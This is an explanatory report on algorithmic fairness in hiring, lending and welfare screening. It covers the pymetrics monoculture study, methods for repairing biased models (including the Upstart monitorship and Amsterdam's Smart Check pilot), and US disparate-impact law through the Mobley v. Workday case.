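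Shared models cause some of this directly. At least 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant to two of those employers would get the same score twice, but few people applied to such a pair. The more common link is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Two models that weight the same results similarly will usually agree, and someone who played badly one day could have those results used in their applications for almost a year.

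Two less troubling factors may also explain the excess. Some applicants may have been a poor fit for all the jobs they chose, in which case careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who apply to ten positions include many who have already failed several times. Most people never faced the problem, since 84 percent applied to only one position. The 4 percent figure for ten applications represents about 20 people.

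### Fictitious applicants and simulated applications

Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters to test whether systemic rejection also occurs without a shared vendor. The economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of the companies probably used algorithms, but not all from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues grouped résumés with the same name and other key traits, and treated each group as one applicant. The share of these applicants who heard back from no company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Among applicants with four applications, it was 29 percent, compared with an expected 33 percent. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

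This is weaker evidence against shared models than it seems. The economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the real differences in skill and experience that lead separate employers to reject the same person. Fictitious applicants also don't stop applying when they succeed. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, acknowledges that hiring managers at different companies often agreed about applicants before companies used algorithms. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors.

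The study's simulation addresses one of these problems. Because a model always gives the same answer to the same input, pymetrics could run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, whether or not they had applied to those positions. It obtained results for 939 people. No one was rejected by every model, and the fewest recommendations anyone received was 52, or 11 percent of the models.

Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also simulated a wider but plausible search. For each person, they found everyone assessed by any of that person's models and listed all the models that had assessed those people. This expanded the average list from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew models at random from each list. It took 25 models for the share of people rejected by every model drawn to fall below 0.1 percent. It would have taken 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

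The simulation sets the number of applications, so people who stop applying after a success can't distort its results. It doesn't show whether the models agree because they share a flaw or because some applicants suit few of the jobs. The figure of 25 also depends on the applicants with the fewest recommendations, since 0.1 percent of 939 people is about one person. It is an average, so it doesn't guarantee success for each applicant. If the least successful person applied to 25 positions with different models, chosen at random from all 495, they would have about a 6 percent chance of failing at all of them.

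### Does a shared model leave more people without jobs?

Philosophers and computer scientists worried about monoculture before anyone had such data. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that excluding the same people across a sector is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes a shared model as a bottleneck that can close off many paths in life at once. *Picking on the Same Person* predicted that systemic rejection would increase even if vendors shared only components, such as training data.

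Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared model does not change the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. The first firm takes its favourite, and the second takes its favourite of the other two. If the firms share one ranking, C comes last and stays jobless in two of the six possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, C stays jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. C's risk is one-third in both cases if every order in the first case and every pair in the second is equally likely.

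If firms used separate algorithms, fewer people would be rejected by every firm only if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score. Hedden and Raghavan point out that this would mean creating more jobs. pymetrics uses a fixed score to recommend candidates, and employers don't have to limit recommendations to the number of vacancies. Both arguments can therefore be right, because similar models can cause more people to fail every screening while the same number of people find work.

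The disagreement is therefore partly about whether passing the screening matters if someone else gets the job. Creel thinks it does, because only those who pass have a chance of being considered by a human, and she favours adding some randomness to the screening. Hedden and Raghavan compare her argument to saying that a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They accept that an interview can be good practice, but they see little benefit in passing a screening that leads to neither an interview nor a job.

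A shared model could still be worse than separate ones if it kept the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. For example, suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. B gets no job, even if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

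Hedden and Raghavan's answer fits pymetrics poorly, though it works better as a defence of other possible shared models. Pymetrics' models scored people on game results that stayed fixed for 330 days, so a new qualification or a good year at work would have made no difference. Hedden and Raghavan call a system that only forwards one firm's scores to the next a caricature of monoculture, but reusing the same game results comes close.

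They also doubt that monoculture is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude a whole racial group. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, a shared one would certainly exclude that group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could never exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by bad luck. They add that discrimination should be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The pymetrics study supports the point about detection, since a single company held the records of 156 employers.

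### Does a shared model lead to worse hiring?

Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg had earlier argued against monoculture. Their 2021 model shows that employers can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm and still make worse hires as a group.

Suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good, and chance decides who hires first. Each employer's own tool ranks the good candidate first 60 percent of the time, while a shared tool does so 70 percent of the time. When a tool is wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The table shows one employer's chance of hiring the good candidate.

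| | Other employer uses its own tool | Other employer uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| This employer uses its own tool | 44% | 40.5% |
| This employer uses the shared tool | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each employer does better with the shared tool, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the good candidate gets hired 85 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent if both use their own tools. When the first employer misses the good candidate, a second employer with a separate tool can correct the mistake, but one with the same tool has no new information. The best arrangement is for one employer to use the shared tool and the other to use its own, which gets the good candidate hired 91 percent of the time.

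Hedden and Raghavan consider this a more serious objection than exclusion, but give three reasons why the loss may be small. Separate algorithms often make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping data. An employer can gain by looking for good candidates whom the shared model misses. And a vendor could combine many separate assessments into one score. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a combined model chose slightly better people than separate algorithms, and both did better than an ordinary shared model. But combining assessments may be impractical, since someone would still have to produce them all.

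They also cite a theoretical result that when firms choose their tools freely, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible total. They expect much smaller losses than that outside unusual cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Both results are about totals, so they don't show which applicants bear the loss.

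The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that if a shared model underrates a type of candidate, no employer hires such people, so nobody finds out that the model was wrong. This is the selective labels problem across a whole market. When employers use separate algorithms, a candidate rejected by one has other chances to be hired and prove the first judgement wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, in which firms always chose whoever looked best and then learned how each hire turned out. Separate algorithms led to better hires than an ordinary shared model and left fewer candidates misjudged at the end. A shared model that began with all the firms' information led to even better hires. But the simulation lets every firm see how its competitors' employees perform, which real firms rarely can. More practically, Bana advises employers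 to regularly let a random selection of applicants past the screening model, whatever their scores, and see how those people do.

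## Can a model be repaired after an audit finds a disparity?

When an audit finds a gap between groups, developers can change the outcome the model predicts, its training data, its training method, or the threshold for a decision. They can also look for another model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap. If nothing works well enough, the organisation can withdraw the model. Most of these repairs reduce accuracy somewhat, and narrowing one gap can widen another.

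### Changing the target or the data

Changing what the model predicts is a good repair to try first, because developers can keep the same inputs and learning algorithm. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained the hospital model to predict illness instead of cost, the Black share of patients with the highest scores nearly doubled. The model became worse at finding expensive patients, and a score calibrated for illness is generally not calibrated for cost. This repair is possible only if someone has recorded data on a better outcome to predict.

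Reweighting keeps the target but changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose a welfare office has files on 100 citizens and 100 non-citizens, and its investigators found problems in 40 and 60 of them respectively. A common formula gives each file this weight:

weight = (group's share of all files × outcome's share of all files) / share of files with both

A citizen with a problem gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.2, or 1.25, and a citizen without one gets 0.83. The weights are reversed for non-citizens. In the weighted data, half of each group has a problem, so an input that only reveals citizenship no longer helps predict a problem.

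This makes sense if investigators were too quick to find fault with non-citizens. If their findings were correct, the new model will tend to underestimate problems among non-citizens and overestimate them among citizens, which makes calibration worse.

Adding training data helps when the algorithm has too few examples from a group to learn what predicts their outcomes. It can make the model more accurate for that group, often with little loss of accuracy for others. But if the labels are biased, adding more data with the same bias will not help.

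### Constraining training or moving thresholds

Developers can also make the algorithm take the gap into account while it learns, by having it minimise:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ allows more prediction error in exchange for a smaller gap. Developers have to choose which gap to include, and any gap they leave out may grow. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model checks the first model's output for disparities and provides feedback to reduce them. Both methods require developers to know or estimate each person's group during training, but not when the model makes decisions.

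Setting a separate threshold for each group changes the decisions but not the scores. Calder's ZIP-code model approves 80 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants. Suppose a default costs $6,000. A western loan, with a 90 percent chance of repayment, then earns $300 on average, while an eastern loan, with an 82 percent chance, loses $260. To approve 80 percent of each group, Calder could lend to 600 more Black applicants from the east, chosen at random.

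That would cut its expected profit from $300,000 to $144,000. About 84 percent of approved Black borrowers would repay, compared with 90 percent of white borrowers, so the model would lose predictive parity. Calder would also refuse some white applicants with the same scores, and from the same neighbourhoods, as Black applicants it approved. American credit law generally forbids lenders to use race in this way.

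### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Model multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate but differ in other ways, including how they affect different groups. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants wrongly approved / wrongly refused | 10 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
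| Black applicants wrongly approved / wrongly refused | 0 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| White approval rate | 70% | 60% |
| Black approval rate | 50% | 60% |

Both models make 20 mistakes, but Model A's mistakes all favour white applicants. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer Model B. Differences like this can come from small choices, such as which inputs to include or which training settings to use.

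*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), drawing on 2022 work by Black and colleagues, uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where equally accurate models disagree about particular people. Procedural multiplicity means that models reach equally accurate predictions in different ways. In one example, two credit models gave identical predictions for everyone, but gender influenced one while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

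A search for a less discriminatory alternative uses multiplicity, the fact that models with similar accuracy can differ in their disparities. Developers train many models, discard those that are too inaccurate, and choose the remaining model with the smallest disparity. They then need to test it on new data, because its disparity may be the smallest partly by chance.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that searching for alternative models will almost certainly find one with a smaller gap than the original, although finding the smallest possible gap is hard. How often the search succeeds depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) counts a model as acceptable if its accuracy is at most ε below the best model's. It allows ε to be above zero because a model that does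 slightly worse on the training data may do as well or better on new data.

### A search at Upstart

Upstart runs an American lending platform whose model uses borrowers' education as well as their credit. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitor its model.

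Before testing began, Upstart changed some of the inputs. It grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average entrance test scores. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one racial group, so that their average matched that of other colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search that followed. The monitor looked for alternative models if a gap was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule. Only the ratio for Black applicants was that low. The monitor used an optimisation program to try many combinations of Upstart's inputs, adjusted the training settings, and retrained the model. Under its rules, an alternative could not create a substantial new gap for another group or predict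 risk much less accurately for a group. The monitor did not check whether the alternative it came to favour met the accuracy rule.

The monitor decided how much accuracy Upstart could give up by looking at how much the existing model's performance varied. Upstart measured error by dividing its loan records into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, then repeating this until it had tested on every part. The average error had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale. The monitor accepted an alternative model if its average error was no more than 10 points worse than the existing model's.

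| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor favoured Model 2. It identified borrowers who would default as well as the existing model did, so its extra error apparently came from predicting early repayment, which also affects investors' returns. Model 4 reduced the gap more, but its error was outside the range and it missed more defaulters. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which Relman Colfax considered untrue because that model overpredicted defaults.

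In a separate test, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the view that small differences in testing may not last. But the evidence is limited because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to remove.

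Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so nobody tried Model 2 on new applicants.

### Where the monitor and Upstart disagreed

Upstart adopted most of the recommendations but rejected the rule for acceptable accuracy. It wanted to compare the existing model and the alternative directly on the same parts of the data. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The existing model's average error is 100, with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative's average of 105, which is within that margin. Upstart would reject the alternative because its error is five points higher on every part.

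Upstart argued that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. Relman Colfax, the monitor, replied in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a difference in accuracy can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Developers tune the existing model to a particular measure of accuracy, so an alternative will often do slightly worse on that measure. If a lender accepts no loss of accuracy, it will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing could become "window-dressing".

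Upstart's test is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another, but it cannot determine how much accuracy a lender should give up to approve more Black applicants. The monitor's rule does not really answer that question either, because the loss it permits depends on how precisely the error was measured. With 15 test results instead of five, the permitted loss would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would only just have passed. A limit set in advance in terms of extra defaults or lost profit would be easier to justify.

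Upstart and the monitor never agreed. Upstart said it had developed a more effective search using adversarial debiasing but, citing operational costs, planned to use it to reduce approval gaps only when the impact ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor recommended using it when the ratio fell below 0.90 and did not verify how well it worked. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart's Nat Hoopes said the company's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's.

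### Learning from people the model would reject

Both sides measured accuracy using only people who had received loans, so approving reliable borrowers whom Upstart had refused would not improve a model's measured accuracy.

A lender can find such borrowers through exploration, which means approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose Calder would normally refuse 10,000 applicants a year, and it lends to 200 of them chosen at random. If 120 repay, Calder can estimate that 60 percent of the 10,000 would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. When it retrains the model, it counts each of these loans 50 times, because each borrower represents 50 of the 10,000 applicants.

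If a default costs $4,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000, these 200 loans lose about $200,000. Calder could reduce the loss to $50,000 by lending only to people just below the threshold, who have a 75 percent chance of repaying, but it would then learn nothing about those further below. Estimates for small groups would also be imprecise. If only 20 of the 200 borrowers were Black, the margin of error for their repayment rate would be about 21 percentage points. Exploration can reveal whether the model is refusing people it should approve, but it does not reduce a gap by itself.

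A second repair for feedback loops is to keep records that the model influenced separate from those it did not. A police force can separate crimes that residents report from those that patrols discover, then discount the discoveries, as in the urn-model correction. A welfare office can record whether a caseworker, a model or a random draw prompted each investigation. Developers can then test a new model on the random cases alone. This leaves them with less data, so their estimates are less precise, especially for small groups. The independent records may also be biased, since some victims never call the police.

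### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried several of these repairs on one model, Smart Check. It began work on the model in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

Smart Check was meant to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation, a job that caseworkers did. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes a procedure in which one employee would check each flagged application, a second would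 investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a kind of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

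Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code through a public records request. The city could not share individual files under privacy law, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The table shows the results for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
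| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city decided to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Doing so would not equalise the false positive rate in the third row. The figures imply that 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of each whole group, it would have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26 percent of the Dutch ones.

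In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city then checked its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers' errors affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

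The city reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, which almost closed the gap between those groups. But the share of flags that were wrong then differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model, which already tended to flag parents wrongly, did so more often. One gap can sometimes shrink without another growing. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but the theorems show only that the measures cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ.

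### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. The errors now fell more heavily on different groups, with women wrongly flagged 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse, the model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

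The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, and describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison to show which performed better.

"Inconclusive" may be an accurate description of the pilot's results on bias. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The new bias against women may therefore have been partly due to chance, though the pilot could not show that the model was fair.

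Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why they fell on different groups.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Screening went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times.

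### Should the city have tried?

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, includes interviews with people on both sides. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, and he valued the project because the city was willing to find out that it did not work. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

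The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project since 2022. It thought using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed inputs such as age in response to the Council's advice, but continued the project. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Council, agreed that caseworkers discriminated too, but thought the city should have dealt with recipients' actual problems, such as the cost of living.

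Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas, worse off without anyone noticing. He also opposed judging an applicant by other people's past behaviour. He suggested building a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A false positive from that model might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

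The Participation Council also objected that the experiment itself affected citizens' fundamental rights. People who need welfare cannot easily refuse to take part. An investigator can demand their bank statements or visit their homes, and payments may be late even if the investigator finds nothing wrong. Chen replied that any solution requires trial and error, and that "you have to pay that cost." One weakness of this reply is that the city decides whether to run an experiment whose burdens fall on the applicants.

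A stronger reply is that continuing with caseworkers also harms people, and that without a trial nobody learns whether a model would harm fewer. But that does not justify every kind of trial, and the city had already shown that it could test a model without consequences for applicants. It could have tested the reweighted model the same way on new applications, and might have discovered the reversal before anyone faced an unnecessary investigation.

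Exploration in lending raises a milder version of the same objection, because the people chosen at random get something they asked for. They can still be harmed. In the Calder example, 80 of the 200 borrowers default, which can damage their credit for years. Calder could make these loans smaller, or agree not to report defaults on them to credit bureaus. In welfare, exploration means investigating randomly chosen applicants whom the model did not flag, which gives them no benefit. A city that needs this information should have staff review the files it already holds before it asks for bank statements or sends anyone to an applicant's home.

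## When is an unequal outcome unlawful, and who is liable?

An employer does not break American law just because its screening model passes fewer women than men, or fewer Black applicants than white ones. The main federal law on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It prohibits disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of one of these traits, and disparate impact, which is using a neutral practice that hurts one group more than another without sufficient justification.

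The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education and a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements kept out Black applicants more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

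### Three steps, and the evidence for each

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a case and attacks the way federal agencies have applied them.

Suppose a screening model passes 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the gap. An auditor can supply the impact ratio, 0.76, and a significance test showing that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures must describe the model's own decisions. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim based on the racial make-up of different jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery, because the workers had not identified the hiring practice responsible.

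The employer must then show that the model is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The useful audit for this compares recruits' scores with their later performance. If managers rate 70 percent of the higher-scoring recruits as good and only 50 percent of the lower-scoring ones, the employer has some evidence. If both figures are 60 percent, the model may be excluding women without identifying better recruits. Selective labels weaken this evidence because the employer has no performance records for people it rejected.

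Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning an equally effective practice with a smaller gap. Suppose an expert retrains the model without an input that penalises career breaks. The new model passes 500 men and 470 women and predicts performance equally well. A plaintiff can rarely build such a model without access to the employer's data.

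The pymetrics study's results for single positions would help a plaintiff with the first step, but its pooled ratios would not. The study has no data on job performance, so it could not help either side with the second step.

### Correcting a model by race

Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes, so an employer can't close the gap by setting separate thresholds for men and women. Less direct corrections can also be unlawful. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

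An employer that finds a gap therefore can't safely undo past decisions just to change the racial result. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to every group while designing a test, before anyone takes it, which is a reason to audit a model before launch.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who chooses the model with the smallest racial gap from several equally accurate ones might be discriminating against people whom another model would have passed. This is hard to reconcile with the third step, which makes an employer liable for refusing that kind of alternative. A developer's choice is easier to defend if the reason for it has nothing to do with race. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, for example, a hospital model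 that predicts illness instead of cost suits a programme meant for sick people, whatever their race.

### The federal retreat

In April 2024 the Justice Department, the EEOC and other federal agencies declared in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing laws covered automated decisions. A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

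In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. In December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules for organisations that receive federal money, on the ground that the underlying statute bans only intentional discrimination. In January 2026 HUD proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact regulation for housing. That withdrawal would not end disparate-impact claims in housing, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. The lending rules matter more, because the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also allows such claims.

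The Office issued its memorandum on Title VII on 9 June 2026. It starts from the principle that the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race and from pressing others to do so. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit over any gap has a reason to manage its racial numbers, as New Haven did. The Office concludes that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact serves as evidence of likely intent. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act similarly.

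This reading would change all three steps.

| Step | The EEOC's 1978 guidelines | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | If the whole hiring process has an adverse impact, the employer should find out which part causes it | The plaintiff must prove that a specific practice caused the gap |
| Necessity | The employer should produce a study showing that the test is valid | Tests and background checks count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary |
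| Alternative | The employer should look for alternatives as part of the study | The plaintiff must prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost |

The Office finds the guidelines' paperwork excessive. A study showing that a test predicts work performance has 34 "essential" items of documentation. Under the Office's reading, the employer in the example would need only a reasonable explanation for its model, and it would win the third step if there were real doubt about the alternative's cost or accuracy. By that standard, Upstart could have refused the alternative model that its monitor favoured, because that model did slightly worse in testing. (Upstart is a lender, so Title VII would not govern its loans.)

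The Office's best support is the 2015 housing case, in which the Supreme Court warned that liability based on a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions. But the three steps already let an employer justify a gap. *Griggs* also counts against the Office's view, because Duke Power lost despite findings that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that those findings were controversial, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point, but the Court did not base its decision on it. The Office also maintains that "business necessity" covers anything helpful to the business, which would leave the word "necessity" with very little meaning.

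The memorandum changes neither Title VII nor court precedent, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory points out. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) treats it as binding on all of them, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green believes it binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it.

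The EEOC has since begun to withdraw its own rules. On 6 July 2026 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to Ogletree, another law firm. Later that month the EEOC (2026) proposed to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff. The Office accepts that statistics can be evidence of intent, but without those reports the agency would have less information for detecting intentional discrimination too.

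### The reply from the states

In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. They also intend to keep enforcing their own states' laws, many of which cover disparate impact.

Defenders of disparate-impact doctrine argue that it targets only unjustified harm, including harm that a less damaging option would avoid. An employer with a good reason for a requirement can keep it. They also argue that such laws don't set groups against each other, because removing an unnecessary barrier opens a job to everyone the barrier kept out.

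Both sides agree that unequal results can help to "smoke out" hidden intent. The Office considers this the doctrine's only legitimate use, while the attorneys general would also apply it to unconscious prejudice and to barriers that nobody intended. This disagreement matters for decision models because a learning algorithm can produce a gap through proxies without anyone at the company wanting it. A plaintiff who had to show likely intent would struggle to challenge such a model, however large the gap.

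The attorneys general are right that a memorandum cannot repeal a statute. But the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states directly, so if the Supreme Court accepted the Office's constitutional argument, employers could use it against state laws too.

### Can the vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruiting platform and was rejected every time. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race.

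Workday was not the employer, so Mobley had to explain why it should be liable for the rejections. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of the employers. The third argument succeeded at this early stage. Federal law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and Judge Rita Lin reasoned that an employer could otherwise escape liability by handing its hiring to someone else. Proskauer, a law firm, explains that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this by letting its software reject candidates or advance them to interview.

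The table gives the main rulings so far.

| Date | Ruling | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Judge Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed a new one | Mobley had not alleged enough to make Workday an employment agency |
| July 2024 | The agent theory went ahead | The allegations, if true, could make Workday liable |
| May 2025 | Judge Lin preliminarily certified a group claim on age | Other applicants aged 40 and over could receive notice and join |
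| March 2026 | The age claims survived a further challenge | Job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law |
| May 2026 | Workday could withhold its bias tests | Attorney-client privilege covered the data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law went ahead | The plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to California |

None of these is a finding of discrimination. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that, on a motion to dismiss, the judge asks whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. Judge Lin rejected the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact.

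**The age claim** is a collective action, which people have to opt in to join. More than 15,000 have done so. Preliminary certification required little evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes a "low bar", which Mobley met by alleging that Workday applied one recommendation system to all the applicants. The court examines certification more closely after both sides have exchanged evidence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

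The March 2026 ruling is less secure than Bussing suggests. Workday argues that the age law does not let applicants sue for disparate impact. Bussing considers this argument weak, but two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have accepted it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Judge Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal on this point immediately. A later appeal could still reverse the ruling.

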